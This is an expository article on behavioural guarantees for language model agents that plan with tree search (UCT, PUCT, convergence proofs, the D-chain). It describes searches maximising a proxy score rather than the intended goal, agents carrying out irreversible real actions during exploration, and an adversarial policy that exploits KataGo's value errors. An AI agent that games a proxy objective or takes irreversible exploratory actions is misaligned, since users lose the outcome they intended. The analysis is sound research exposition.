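# Behavioral guarantees for language model agents that plan with tree search

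## How a language model plans with a search tree, and what a guarantee can say

Tree search is a planning method in which a program considers the actions available in its current situation, works out where each would lead, and repeats this from the resulting situations until it finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Chess programs and route planners have used it for decades, and since 2023 researchers have also built language model agents that use it. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and an agent is a system that uses such a model to choose actions. In these agents, the model suggests the actions and usually judges the situations too, often in domains where nobody has written down the rules.

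Tree search is appealing partly because computer scientists have proved that some search rules find the best action in the long run, and that others find a solution within a known amount of work. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a language model on its own. The theorems apply to an agent that runs a language model inside a search only if their assumptions hold. Those assumptions concern the suggestions, the judgments and the environment, and the language model supplies the first two and sometimes the third.

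### A small puzzle as a tree

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and must make 24 using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with each number used exactly once. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each step replaces two numbers with one, so every attempt ends after three steps.

A search tree records the situations that the search has reached (the nodes) and the actions that lead from one to the next (the edges). The root, where the search begins, holds 4, 7, 8, 8. The edge "8 ÷ 8 = 1" leads from there to a node that holds 1, 4, 7. There are 22 possible first steps, if 7 − 4 and 4 − 7 count separately. Each is followed by at most 18 second steps, and each of those by at most six third steps, so there are at most 2,376 complete attempts. An ordinary program can try them all in a moment. Eight of the 22 first steps can still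 lead to 24, and the other 14 are dead ends.

Most agent tasks have too many possibilities to list in full like this. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, points out that when an action is a piece of text, the number of possible actions grows exponentially with its length, so the search can look at only a few of them. Sharon splits a language model search into a mechanism that proposes steps, one that evaluates partial solutions, a test for finished solutions, and a strategy for exploring the tree. All four are easy to see in the puzzle.

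The language model acts as the proposal function when it suggests candidate next actions. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave the model the remaining numbers and asked it to write some possible next steps. The model's coverage is the total probability it gives to actions that can still lead to a solution. At the root of the example, coverage is the total probability of the eight good first steps. If it is zero, the agent cannot find a solution under any search rule.

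The value function scores how promising a node is. Yao and colleagues used the same language model for this as well, and had it rate each candidate three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". In the puzzle, a node's true value is 1 if 24 can still be reached and 0 if it cannot. The value error is the difference between the score and the true value. The first step 7 − 4 = 3, which leaves 3, 8 and 8, is easy to misjudge. A quick look suggests a high score because 3 × 8 = 24, but the true value is 0 because there is no way to use the other 8 and still get 24.

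The goal test determines whether a finished attempt counts as a solution. For this puzzle, a few lines of code can work out the equation, compare the result with 24, and check that each number occurs once. Such a program is a sound checker, meaning that it never accepts a wrong solution. No such program exists for a task like creative writing, so a language model has to perform the goal test too.

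The budget is the limit on search effort, and its size depends on what one counts. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that on the Game of 24, Tree of Thoughts visited about 70 nodes and made four model calls at each, which is roughly 280 calls for one puzzle. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want researchers to report the effort for proposing, scoring and checking separately, along with elapsed time, because published gains often don't separate them.

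### How Monte Carlo tree search spends its budget

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grew out of programs for the board game Go, and Rémi Coulom named it in 2006. It repeats a cycle, and each round is one simulation. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle for language models in four phases: selection, expansion, simulation and back-propagation.

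Suppose the language model has proposed three first steps for the numbers 4, 7, 8, 8, and the value function has scored each once. The probabilities and scores below are made up.

| First step | Numbers left | Proposal probability | First score | Is 24 within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 − 4 = 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | no |
| 8 + 8 = 16 | 4, 7, 16 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| 8 ÷ 8 = 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | yes |

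If those three scores count as three simulations, the fourth begins with selection. The search moves down from the root, and at each node it follows the action with the highest sum of average score and exploration bonus, which favors actions it has seldom tried. It has tried each of the three actions once, so their bonuses are equal and it selects 7 − 4 = 3, which has the highest score, 0.8. In the expansion phase, the language model proposes a continuation, say 3 × 8 = 24, and the search adds a node that holds 8 and 24. The simulation phase plays the attempt out to the end with 24 + 8 = 32, which fails the goal test and scores 0. Back-propagation updates the averages along the path with this result, and the average for 7 − 4 = 3 drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

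Now 8 ÷ 8 = 1 is ahead, so the fifth simulation selects it, expands it with 7 − 1 = 6, plays out 4 × 6 = 24 and returns a result of 1, which raises the average from 0.6 to 0.8. Two simulations have corrected a misleading first estimate. Many systems skip the playout and use the value function's score of the new node as the result. This saves computation, but the correction is then only as accurate as the scores deeper in the tree.

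The selection rule in this example is UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}\,\right]$$

Here s is the node at which the search is choosing, a is a candidate action there, and a* is the action it follows. Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that took a at s. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through s, N(s,a) is the number of those that took a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c sets how much exploration counts. The formula comes from UCB1, a rule for a gambler who wants to play the best of several slot machines but has to find out which one it is. UCB1 is the same sum with c = √2 and a single choice to make. UCT treats every node of the tree as such a set of machines.

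With c = 1, the sums after the fourth simulation are 0.6 + 1.18 = 1.78 for 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 0.3 + 1.18 = 1.48 for 8 + 8 = 16, and 0.4 + 0.83 = 1.23 for 7 − 4 = 3. The language model's probabilities play no part. PUCT, a later rule that *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) traces to Rosin (2011) and to the 2016 paper on the Go program AlphaGo, brings them in. In its usual form it reads:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right]$$

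P(s,a) is the probability that the proposal function gives to action a at node s, and the other symbols keep their meaning. From the same counts, again with c = 1, PUCT scores 8 ÷ 8 = 1 at 0.80, 7 − 4 = 3 at 0.73, and 8 + 8 = 16 at 0.60, so 8 ÷ 8 = 1 wins narrowly. If the language model had given probability 0.05 to 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and 0.65 to 7 − 4 = 3, their scores would have been 0.65 and 0.83, and the search would have gone back into the dead end. PUCT therefore saves a lot of effort if the model gives high probability to good actions, and wastes effort otherwise.

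Language model agents also commonly use best-first search and beam search. Best-first search always expands the highest-scoring open node anywhere in the tree, whereas MCTS walks down from the root each time and updates its averages with what it finds below. Beam search goes through the tree level by level, keeping a fixed number of the best-scoring nodes and dropping the rest for good, whereas MCTS can return to a branch it has neglected. Pruning means dropping a branch so that the search explores nothing below it in that run. A beam of width one would keep 7 − 4 = 3 from the table and be unable to solve the puzzle after the first step.

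### The systems of 2023

These methods reached language models within a few months in 2023, and the results from that year are now dated. In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 relatively hard games. When the model wrote out its steps in one go, it solved 4% of the games, and about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step. Tree of Thoughts solved 74% with a beam of five and 45% with a beam of one. Drawing 100 independent answers per game and counting the game as solved if any answer was right gave 49%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the 74%.

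Hao and colleagues published RAP (Reasoning via Planning) in the same month. It runs MCTS with UCT, using the language model both to propose actions and to predict the situation that would follow each one. In October, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) presented LATS in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*. LATS carries out the actions in a real or simulated environment and observes the results. On the Game of 24 with the weaker GPT-3.5, they measured success rates of 20% for Tree of Thoughts, 40% for RAP and 44% for LATS.

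None of these success rates is a guarantee. They report how often a system worked on a set of problems with a given model.

### Five kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a proven statement that the search has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. Five kinds of guarantee matter for language model agents.

1. Convergence in the limit: as the budget grows without end, the search settles on a best action. Example: the chance that UCT recommends a dead-end first step for 4, 7, 8, 8 falls towards zero.
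2. A bound at a finite budget: the search reaches its goal, or comes within a known distance of it, after a stated amount of effort. Example: if the language model gives a three-step solution a probability of at least 1%, the search finds a solution within 400 node expansions.
3. Improvement over the unaided proposal function: the action that the search picks is on average at least as good as one drawn straight from the language model. Example: the search picks one of the eight good first steps at least as often as the model would alone.
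4. Soundness: the search accepts no wrong solution. Example: whatever it returns does equal 24 and does use 4, 7, 8 and 8 once each.
5. Completeness: if a solution exists, the search finds one. Example: since 4, 7, 8, 8 has a solution, the search does not come back empty-handed.

These guarantees are separate. For example, a program that never returns anything is still sound. Convergence may be of little practical use, since the limit can be very far away. The meaning of each of the five guarantees depends on its assumptions about the proposals, the scores and the environment.

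Completeness proofs mostly assume that expanding a node yields the same full list of actions each time. Sharon notes that a language model breaks this assumption, because it proposes a small random sample of actions that changes from call to call. If the three steps in the table had been 7 − 4, 8 + 8 and 8 − 8, all dead ends, a search that never samples more candidates could run forever without solving the puzzle. UCT would still converge, but only to the best of these three steps.

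For the scores, the classical example is A*, a form of best-first search that adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. It finds an optimal solution if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*). Sharon reviewed twelve published set-ups of language model search and found that none computes its scores from an explicit model of the domain. Each used a model's estimate, and nothing in how a language model produces that estimate prevents it from exceeding the true cost. Convergence proofs for MCTS have a weaker requirement, that the estimates stabilize as the search repeats them. Even this can fail in LATS, which has the model comment on its failed attempts and adds those comments to later prompts, so the same node may get a different score later.

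In the Game of 24, the environment introduces no errors as long as a computer does the arithmetic. In RAP, the language model predicts the next situation. If it wrote 7 − 1 = 5, the tree below that node would be for a different puzzle, and a convergence theorem would still apply, but to that puzzle instead of the original one.

Guarantees that search will improve on the unaided proposal function are rare. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo, does not guarantee improvement when the number of simulations is small, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a proof of improvement unusual among variants of MCTS. Gumbel MuZero, from 2022, has such a proof. At the root, it draws several different candidate actions at random, with more probable actions more likely to be drawn. It then divides its simulations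 over rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round. The idea behind the proof is that drawing several options and taking the best does no worse on average than drawing one and taking it, provided one can tell which is best.

*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among the theorem's conditions. With the made-up numbers above, the language model alone would pick the good step, 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 20% of the time. A search that scored each candidate once and took the highest would always pick 7 − 4 = 3, reducing the chance of success to zero. This would not contradict the theorem, because the value estimates would be unreliable.

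Soundness is by far the easiest guarantee to secure. It requires only a goal test that makes no mistakes and has accurate information about the situation, regardless of the quality of the proposals or scores. Yet Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, found that recent methods for planning with language models were inefficient and had given up both soundness and completeness. In their alternative, the model writes the rules of the puzzle as code once, with one function that lists the legal next steps and another that tests for the goal. An ordinary search program then uses this code to find a solution without calling the model. At first, a person had to help correct the code. Cao, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person with automatic tests and reported 100% accuracy in every domain they tried.

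This recovers the classical guarantees for any task whose rules fit into a short program, provided the program is correct. Tests make that likely but don't prove it. The method doesn't help with tasks whose rules nobody can write down. Completeness may be the first guarantee to give up. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), which had language models write programs for classical planning problems, found that soundness was important for performance but completeness was not always necessary.

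### The scored goal and the intended goal

A search works with whatever its scores and goal test measure, which this section calls the scored goal. The intended goal is what the people who set the task want. Every guarantee in the list is about the scored goal, because the proofs use quantities such as Q(s,a), which is an average of scores, and none that represent the intended goal.

For the Game of 24, the two goals coincide if the goal test includes every requirement. *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) gives a reward of 1 to an equation that is valid, equals 24 and uses each number once, and −1 to anything else. Without the requirement to use each number once, the dead end 7 − 4 = 3, 3 × 8 = 24, which leaves an 8 unused, would count as a solution. A sound and complete search would then return it without violating its guarantees.

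Outside puzzles, there is commonly a gap between the score a search maximizes and success at the task. When Zhou and colleagues applied LATS to programming tasks, a language model wrote four tests for each task, and the search maximized the share of these tests that a program passed. The researchers then graded the chosen program on the real tests. A program can pass the four invented tests and still be wrong, and no theorem about MCTS addresses how often that happens. On WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent gets partial credit for each requested feature of the product it buys. LATS had a higher average score than an earlier system trained specially for the task (75.9 against 67.5), but it bought a fully matching product less often (38% of cases against 45%). The difference in purchases is small, given that LATS was tested on only 50 shopping requests, but it shows that the ranking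 of two systems can change with the measure.

Even with a perfect goal test, the guarantees have a second limit. All five cover the action the search recommends, the solution it returns, or the effort it needs, but not what the agent does during the search. Some even require the agent to do things that nobody would want as a final answer. In UCT, the bonus of a neglected action keeps growing with the logarithm of N(s), so the search returns to every candidate repeatedly, however bad, and the proof of convergence relies on this. A complete search must also be ready to try whatever might lead to a solution.

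While the tree exists only as text, exploring a step such as 7 − 4 = 3 takes a few model calls and harms nobody. But LATS expands a node by carrying out the proposed actions, five at a time on WebShop and over as many as 30 attempts per request. That is fine in a simulated store that resets itself, but in a real one, exploring the branch "buy" means buying, and some actions cannot be undone. Anyone who wants a guarantee about what the agent does during the search has to state and prove it as a separate property, for instance as a rule about which actions the search may carry out.

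## The UCT and AlphaZero search rules: convergence in the limit, and how long it can take

The best-known guarantee for MCTS is a 2006 theorem that UCT converges to the best action. Its proof had a gap, and no one published a repair for thirteen years. The repaired theorem still leaves open how long convergence takes. On some trees with only about a million leaves, AlphaZero's selection rule needs more simulations than any computer could run. AlphaZero and its relatives nevertheless play Go better than any human, so their strength must come from something other than the theorem.

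### The theorem of 2006 and the gap in its proof

In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári considered tasks that end after at most D steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, and multiplied UCT's exploration bonus by D. They stated that the average result at the root approaches the true value, with an expected gap on the order of log(n)/n after n simulations. They also stated that the probability of the search recommending a wrong action falls to zero as one over some power of n.

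Their proof works upward from the bottom of the tree. In a tree of depth one, choosing a move is like choosing among slot machines, and UCB1 already had a guarantee for that case. Suppose a machine has had s of the t plays so far. If its payoffs are independent and always follow the same distribution, the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by more than UCB1's bonus, √(2 ln t / s), is at most 1/t⁴. The same bound applies to the chance that the average falls short by more than the bonus. A good machine therefore rarely looks bad for long. Kocsis and Szepesvári then argued that choosing a move one level higher is also like choosing among slot machines, so the same reasoning applies at each level up to the root.

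Inside a tree, however, the payoffs are neither independent nor stationary. Take the step 8 ÷ 8 = 1 in the puzzle 4, 7, 8, 8, which leaves 1, 4 and 7. On the first visits to this step, the search has little data on which continuation is good, and many attempts end with a payoff of 0. Later it favors 7 − 1 = 6, and a payoff of 1 becomes more common. From the root, the step is therefore a slot machine whose average payoff rises as it is played. The payoffs also depend on each other, because the early ones determine which continuation the search tries next.

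Kocsis and Szepesvári allowed for the drift by assuming only that the averages converge and that large deviations stay as rare as the exploration bonus requires. They tried to show that if both properties hold at one level of the tree, they also hold at the level above. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) points out that this argument fails because a lemma used to establish the second property requires certain variables to be conditionally independent, and they are not.

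The same statement probably can't be proved by a cleverer argument. Shah and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Audibert and others that UCB's regret has heavy tails even with ordinary, independent slot machines. Very bad runs become rarer only polynomially, whereas the 2006 proof needs them to become rarer exponentially. Salomon and Audibert showed in 2011 that no rule can do better unless it knows the budget in advance. A parent node's payoffs come from UCB running below it, so a logarithmic bonus is too small for the very bad runs that may occur there. According to *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025), the exponential claim holds only in the lowest layer of the tree.

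The gap undermines the stated convergence rate more than the convergence itself. Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, argues that UCT still converges because its growing bonus makes it keep returning to every action. Chang adds that nobody seems to have stated this formally. The argument does not establish a convergence rate.

### The repair, and the error that remains

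Shah and colleagues kept the upward induction but used a weaker property, assuming only that large deviations become polynomially rare. They proved that if the results below a node have this property, the node's own results also have it, with a smaller exponent, provided the exploration bonus is large enough. The bonus that works is a constant times t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), where t is now the number of visits to the parent node and s is the number of visits to the action. The following table compares three bonuses for an action with 100 visits, leaving out constants and proposal probabilities.

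| Rule | Bonus | Parent has 10,000 visits | Parent has 100 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1, as in UCT | √(2 ln t / s) | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Shah and colleagues | t^(1/4) / s^(1/2) | 1 | 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero | t^(1/2) / s | 1 | 100 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, a bonus of 10 forces the search to return to the action whatever its average, while a bonus of 0.61 may not. Shah and colleagues observed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, already used a polynomial bonus, which its developers chose without this theory. Shah and colleagues proved their theorem for their own bonus, not AlphaGo Zero's.

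In the best case, the theorem reads:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_n(s)\big]-V^*(s)\,\right|\;\le\;\delta\,\varepsilon_0+O\!\left(n^{-1/2}\right),\qquad \delta=\gamma^{H}$$

Here V̂ₙ(s) is the search's estimate for the root s after n simulations, and V*(s) is the root's true value. The search goes down to a fixed depth H and calls the value function there. ε₀ is that function's largest error in any situation. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. The last term is the sampling error, which shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n. Halving this bound takes four times as many simulations.

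The first term doesn't depend on n, so no budget reduces it. To see where δ comes from, suppose the scores of a node's children are each wrong by at most ε₀. The best score is also wrong by at most ε₀, because taking a maximum cannot enlarge the worst error. The node's value is the reward for the step plus γ times that best score, so its error is at most γε₀. The bound is γ²ε₀ one level further up, and γ^H ε₀ after H levels. If the value function is wrong by up to 0.2 and the search looks ten steps ahead, the error at the root is at most about 0.07 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.18 for γ = 0.99. Without discounting (γ = 1), it can be the full 0.2.

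The theorem has further conditions: a finite set of actions, rewards within fixed limits, actions with predictable effects, a fixed value function, and a single best action at each node. A language model search meets some of them. Its list of actions is finite once the model has made its proposals, although V*(s) then means the best value reachable through those proposals. If an action only appends text, its effect is predictable. The value function is fixed if the model and prompt stay the same and the search stores each score, but it isn't fixed in LATS, where the prompts change during the search. Even the small puzzle doesn't have a single best action at each node, because eight first steps are equally good.

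Several later papers extend polynomial bonuses to more complex settings. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* allows actions to have random effects, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adds continuous actions such as steering angles. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replaces the average reward with a risk-sensitive measure. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) includes a theorem for agents that observe only part of their situation. The theorem requires every observation that can follow an action to have at least some fixed probability. If that minimum were 1%, a click could lead to at most 100 different pages.

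Chang mainly objects to the constants that the O-notation hides. Chang reworked the proof and found that the sampling error contains a factor H·A/Δ², where H is the depth of the tree, A is the number of actions per node, and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best. If two actions tie for best, Δ is zero and the factor is infinite, which is why the theorem needs a single best action. Chang's example has two actions per step, a depth of 15 and Δ² = 0.1, so the factor is 300. Taken at face value, the bound on the sampling error then falls below 0.1 only after nine million simulations. The whole tree has 32,768 leaves, so with noise-free rewards a program could visit them all.

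Chang also compared the repaired UCT with a cruder method, which treats each complete plan as a slot machine and uses UCB1 to choose among them. The cruder method's error shrinks like ln(n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n, and it does not require predictable effects or a single best plan. But its constant grows exponentially with the depth, and with the numbers above it takes nearly half a billion simulations for its error bound to fall below the repaired UCT's. The comparison shows that the rate at which an error vanishes in the limit is a poor guide to which search works better at a realistic budget. Chang does not recommend the cruder method, and concludes that no theory yet explains why UCT does so well in practice.

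### From a wrong score to a wrong action

A good estimate at the root matters only if it leads to good actions, and an older result bounds the loss from acting on imperfect estimates. Suppose an agent always takes the action whose next situation scores best, and the value error never exceeds ε. At worst, the agent underrates the best action by γε and overrates an inferior one by γε, so it can lose up to 2γε in one decision. It can lose this much at every decision, but each step into the future discounts the loss by a factor of γ, so the total is at most 2γε·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ). *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on learned controllers, restates this bound as a lemma.

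An agent that looks h steps ahead instead of one shrinks the error by γ another h − 1 times before it chooses. Its loss compared with perfect play is therefore at most

$$\frac{2\,\gamma^{h}\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This assumes that the search below the root is exact, so it describes the best that MCTS could achieve with an unlimited budget. For a value error of at most 0.1, the bound comes to:

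| Discount factor γ | One step ahead | 10 steps ahead | 50 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | 199.8 | 198.0 | 190.2 |
| 1 | no bound | no bound | no bound |

Many agent tasks give a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent can lose at most 1 on such a task, so entries above 1 are uninformative. The bound first falls below 1 at seven steps with γ = 0.9 and at 299 steps with γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound at any depth.

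The problem goes beyond the formula. If only reaching the goal counts, no matter how late, then every situation from which the goal is still reachable has a true value of 1. Suppose an agent in an online store can open a product page, go back, and open it again. Both pages have the value 1, since the agent can still buy the product from either. An error-free value function gives both the same score, so an agent that follows the scores may go back and forth forever. Its loss is then 1 although ε is 0, so no bound proportional to ε can hold.

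The designer can add a discount, but this changes the objective that the search optimizes. With γ = 0.9, a full success after 20 steps is worth 0.12 at the start, and partial credit of 0.3 after five steps is worth 0.18. The partial result is then the correct choice under the discounted objective, regardless of what the user wanted.

A limit on the number of steps helps more. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) studies tasks with exactly H decisions and no discount. If each update of the stored values adds an error of at most ε, an agent that looks h steps ahead loses at most (2H/h)·ε. For 20 decisions, an error of 0.1 and a lookahead of four steps, the bound is 1, which again guarantees nothing for a task with a single reward of 1. A lookahead of ten steps lowers the bound to 0.4.

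These bounds can be far too pessimistic. In the Game of 24, every attempt ends after three steps, so the agent cannot go in circles, and each true value is either 0 or 1. If the value function's error is always below 0.5, every position that can still reach 24 scores above every dead end, and choosing the highest-scoring step solves the puzzle as long as the model proposes a good step each time. However, all these results define ε as the largest error at any position, so a language model that judges most positions correctly may still have a very large ε. For example, a single position like 3, 8, 8, with a score of 0.8 and a true value of 0, raises ε to at least 0.8.

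### The D-chain

Even when the scores contain no error or randomness, the search can take impractically long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed this with a tree known as the D-chain. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to the selection rule that AlphaGo and AlphaZero share.

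In a D-chain, the agent chooses at each of D steps whether to continue or leave. With D = 20, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.95, and the reward for leaving drops by 0.05 at each later step, reaching 0 at the last. Continuing at all 20 steps gives a reward of 1. The exits therefore get steadily worse along the best path, and the search finds no reward higher than 0.95 until it continues through all 20 steps.

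Let m(d) be the number of simulations that have passed through the node d steps along the chain by the time the search is about to reach the reward of 1 for the first time. At each node on the way, the selection rule has to prefer going on to leaving. Leaving has so far paid at least 1/D more on average than going on, because every exit further along pays less. The exploration bonus has to make up the difference. With the AlphaZero rule and equal proposal probabilities for the two actions, this requires

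$$c\,\frac{\sqrt{m(d-1)}}{m(d)+1}\;\ge\;\frac1D,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad m(d-1)\;\ge\;\left(\frac{m(d)+1}{cD}\right)^{2}$$

where c is the exploration constant times the proposal probability of one half. The bonus for going on can exceed the bonus for leaving only if the search has gone on less often than it has left, so m(d − 1) is also at least 2m(d). Each node thus needs at least the larger of these two numbers. The last choice on the chain, at d = 19, has had two simulations, one for the node itself and one for its exit. With c = 2, the count then grows as follows on the way back to the root:

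| Steps from the root | Minimum number of simulations through the node |
|---|---|
| 19 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 |
| 8 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 10,491 |
| 6 | about 68,800 |
| 5 | 3.0 million |
| 4 | 5.5 billion |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁵⁵ |
| 0 (the root) | 5.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ |

For the first eleven levels the count merely doubles. Once it passes 3,200, squaring takes over, and eight squarings do the rest. A complete binary tree of depth 20 has 1,048,576 leaves, so a program that tried every path in order would find the reward after about a million attempts at most. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸ for the same case, but its closed formula gives 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The iteration above is tighter than the formula.)

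UCT takes even longer, because its bonus grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. Under the corresponding inequalities for D = 20, the number of simulations through the node three steps from the root already has about 860 billion digits.

The repaired bonus can also take an impractical number of simulations. Coquelin and Munos examined a rule with the bonus t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), the same form that Shah and colleagues later proved to converge. With a constant of one in front of the bonus, the inequalities for this rule require only about half a million simulations at depth 20, but about 3 × 10¹² at depth 25 and more than 10¹¹¹ at depth 30, where the tree has roughly a billion leaves. The two results are compatible because convergence at a rate of 1/√n allows a constant of any size, and the constant can depend on the tree.

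Coquelin and Munos attribute UCT's slow convergence to excessive optimism. The exploration bonus is supposed to make a node's score an upper bound on its true value, so that the search doesn't abandon a good branch too early. In a tree, the average result below a good node can stay far below the node's true value for a long time, and the usual bonus doesn't cover the difference. They proposed a safer version of UCT with a much larger bonus near the root. In a tree of depth D, its regret after n simulations is at most of the order of (1 + √2)^D·√n, up to a logarithmic factor, which avoids the explosion in regret. But at depth 20 the first factor is about 45 million, and the search spends a very long time trying all branches almost equally, even when one is plainly better.

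The result has three limits for practical systems. The first is that it relies on rewards designed to mislead the search. Each correct step makes the available alternatives look worse, all the way to the end, and few natural tasks work this way. But a mild version is quite conceivable, such as a coding task in which a quick workaround passes most tests while the proper solution breaks nearly everything until its last step.

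The second limit is that the table assumes an uninformative proposal function. If the function assigned a probability of 0.9 to continuing down the chain at every node, the same inequalities would give a minimum of only a few dozen simulations, too low to rule anything out. With a probability of 0.1, the minimum would be higher than in the table. Levin tree search has a guarantee based on this dependence on the proposal probabilities. Language models do assign informative probabilities, but to lower the minimum on a D-chain, they would have to favor the path that looks worse at every step.

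Orseau and Munos themselves point out the third limit, which is that the argument applies only to a search that returns to exits it has already explored. In a deterministic environment, returning to them reveals nothing new, so a program can mark finished branches and never enter them again. Such a program would try each exit once and reach the end of the chain in 21 attempts. If each exit instead led to a large subtree of equally mediocre leaves, marking finished branches would limit the search to one visit per leaf. This adds little overhead, and any agent with repeatable actions and stable scores can do it.

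### Why such search plays Go so well

The D-chain is a worst case, and most trees are easier. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, with a bonus adapted to deterministic games. The number of simulations it needed to find the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D is the depth. This is the square root of the number of leaves, and about as good as alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs at the time. One of their test sets had two moves per position and a depth of 20, the same shape as the tree on which the AlphaZero rule needs 10¹⁰⁷ simulations, so the difference in difficulty comes from how the rewards are laid out.

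In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) asked why UCT had transformed computer Go but failed in chess. They replaced its random playouts with the position scores of an established chess program, but even with 50,000 simulations, UCT was only about as strong as an exhaustive search two moves deep. They attributed this to traps, which are positions where a plausible move allows a short, forced sequence that leaves the player much worse off. They found at least one trap in 52% of 50 grandmaster games. UCT scores a move by its average result, so one devastating reply among many harmless ones barely lowers the score until the search has concentrated on that reply. In artificial trees, the time UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices.

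Since then, Leela Chess Zero, which combines an AlphaZero-style search with a trained neural network, has won a cup of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Chess still has the traps it had in 2012, but a network now proposes moves and scores positions far better than random playouts or the older formulas did.

The same holds for Go, as the open-source program KataGo shows. The program plays games against itself and trains its network on them to imitate the moves that the search chooses and to predict the winner. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2022 network was comparable to a top-100 European player without any search. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play by a later network at 64 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one simulation. Sixty-four simulations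 are far too few for a convergence theorem to matter, and the search mainly corrects a network that already plays very well.

### How adversaries beat KataGo

If the strength lies in the network, the search should be weak where the network is wrong. Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by training an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies, but could not see the network's parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

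The adversary loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole group. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move.

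More search reduces the damage slowly, as the first four rows of the table show. The other rows are for defended versions, each facing an adversary it had not trained against.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | no search | 100% |
| 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 network | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
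| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 network, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network, with still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network type (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary still wins most games as KataGo's search grows more than 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, so the drop in the adversary's win rate from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the overall decline is clear.

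All of this is consistent with the convergence theorems. Go has no discount, so δ is 1 and lookahead alone does not shrink an error in the scores. In the ring positions, the network predicts an almost certain win in a game it is about to lose, which is close to the largest value error possible. It makes the same error across a whole family of related positions, so the search keeps getting the same wrong evaluation until it reaches the capture itself. Ordinary opponents hardly ever reach these positions in tests, but an adversary steers every game into them, so the result depends on the largest value error, which is the ε in the bounds.

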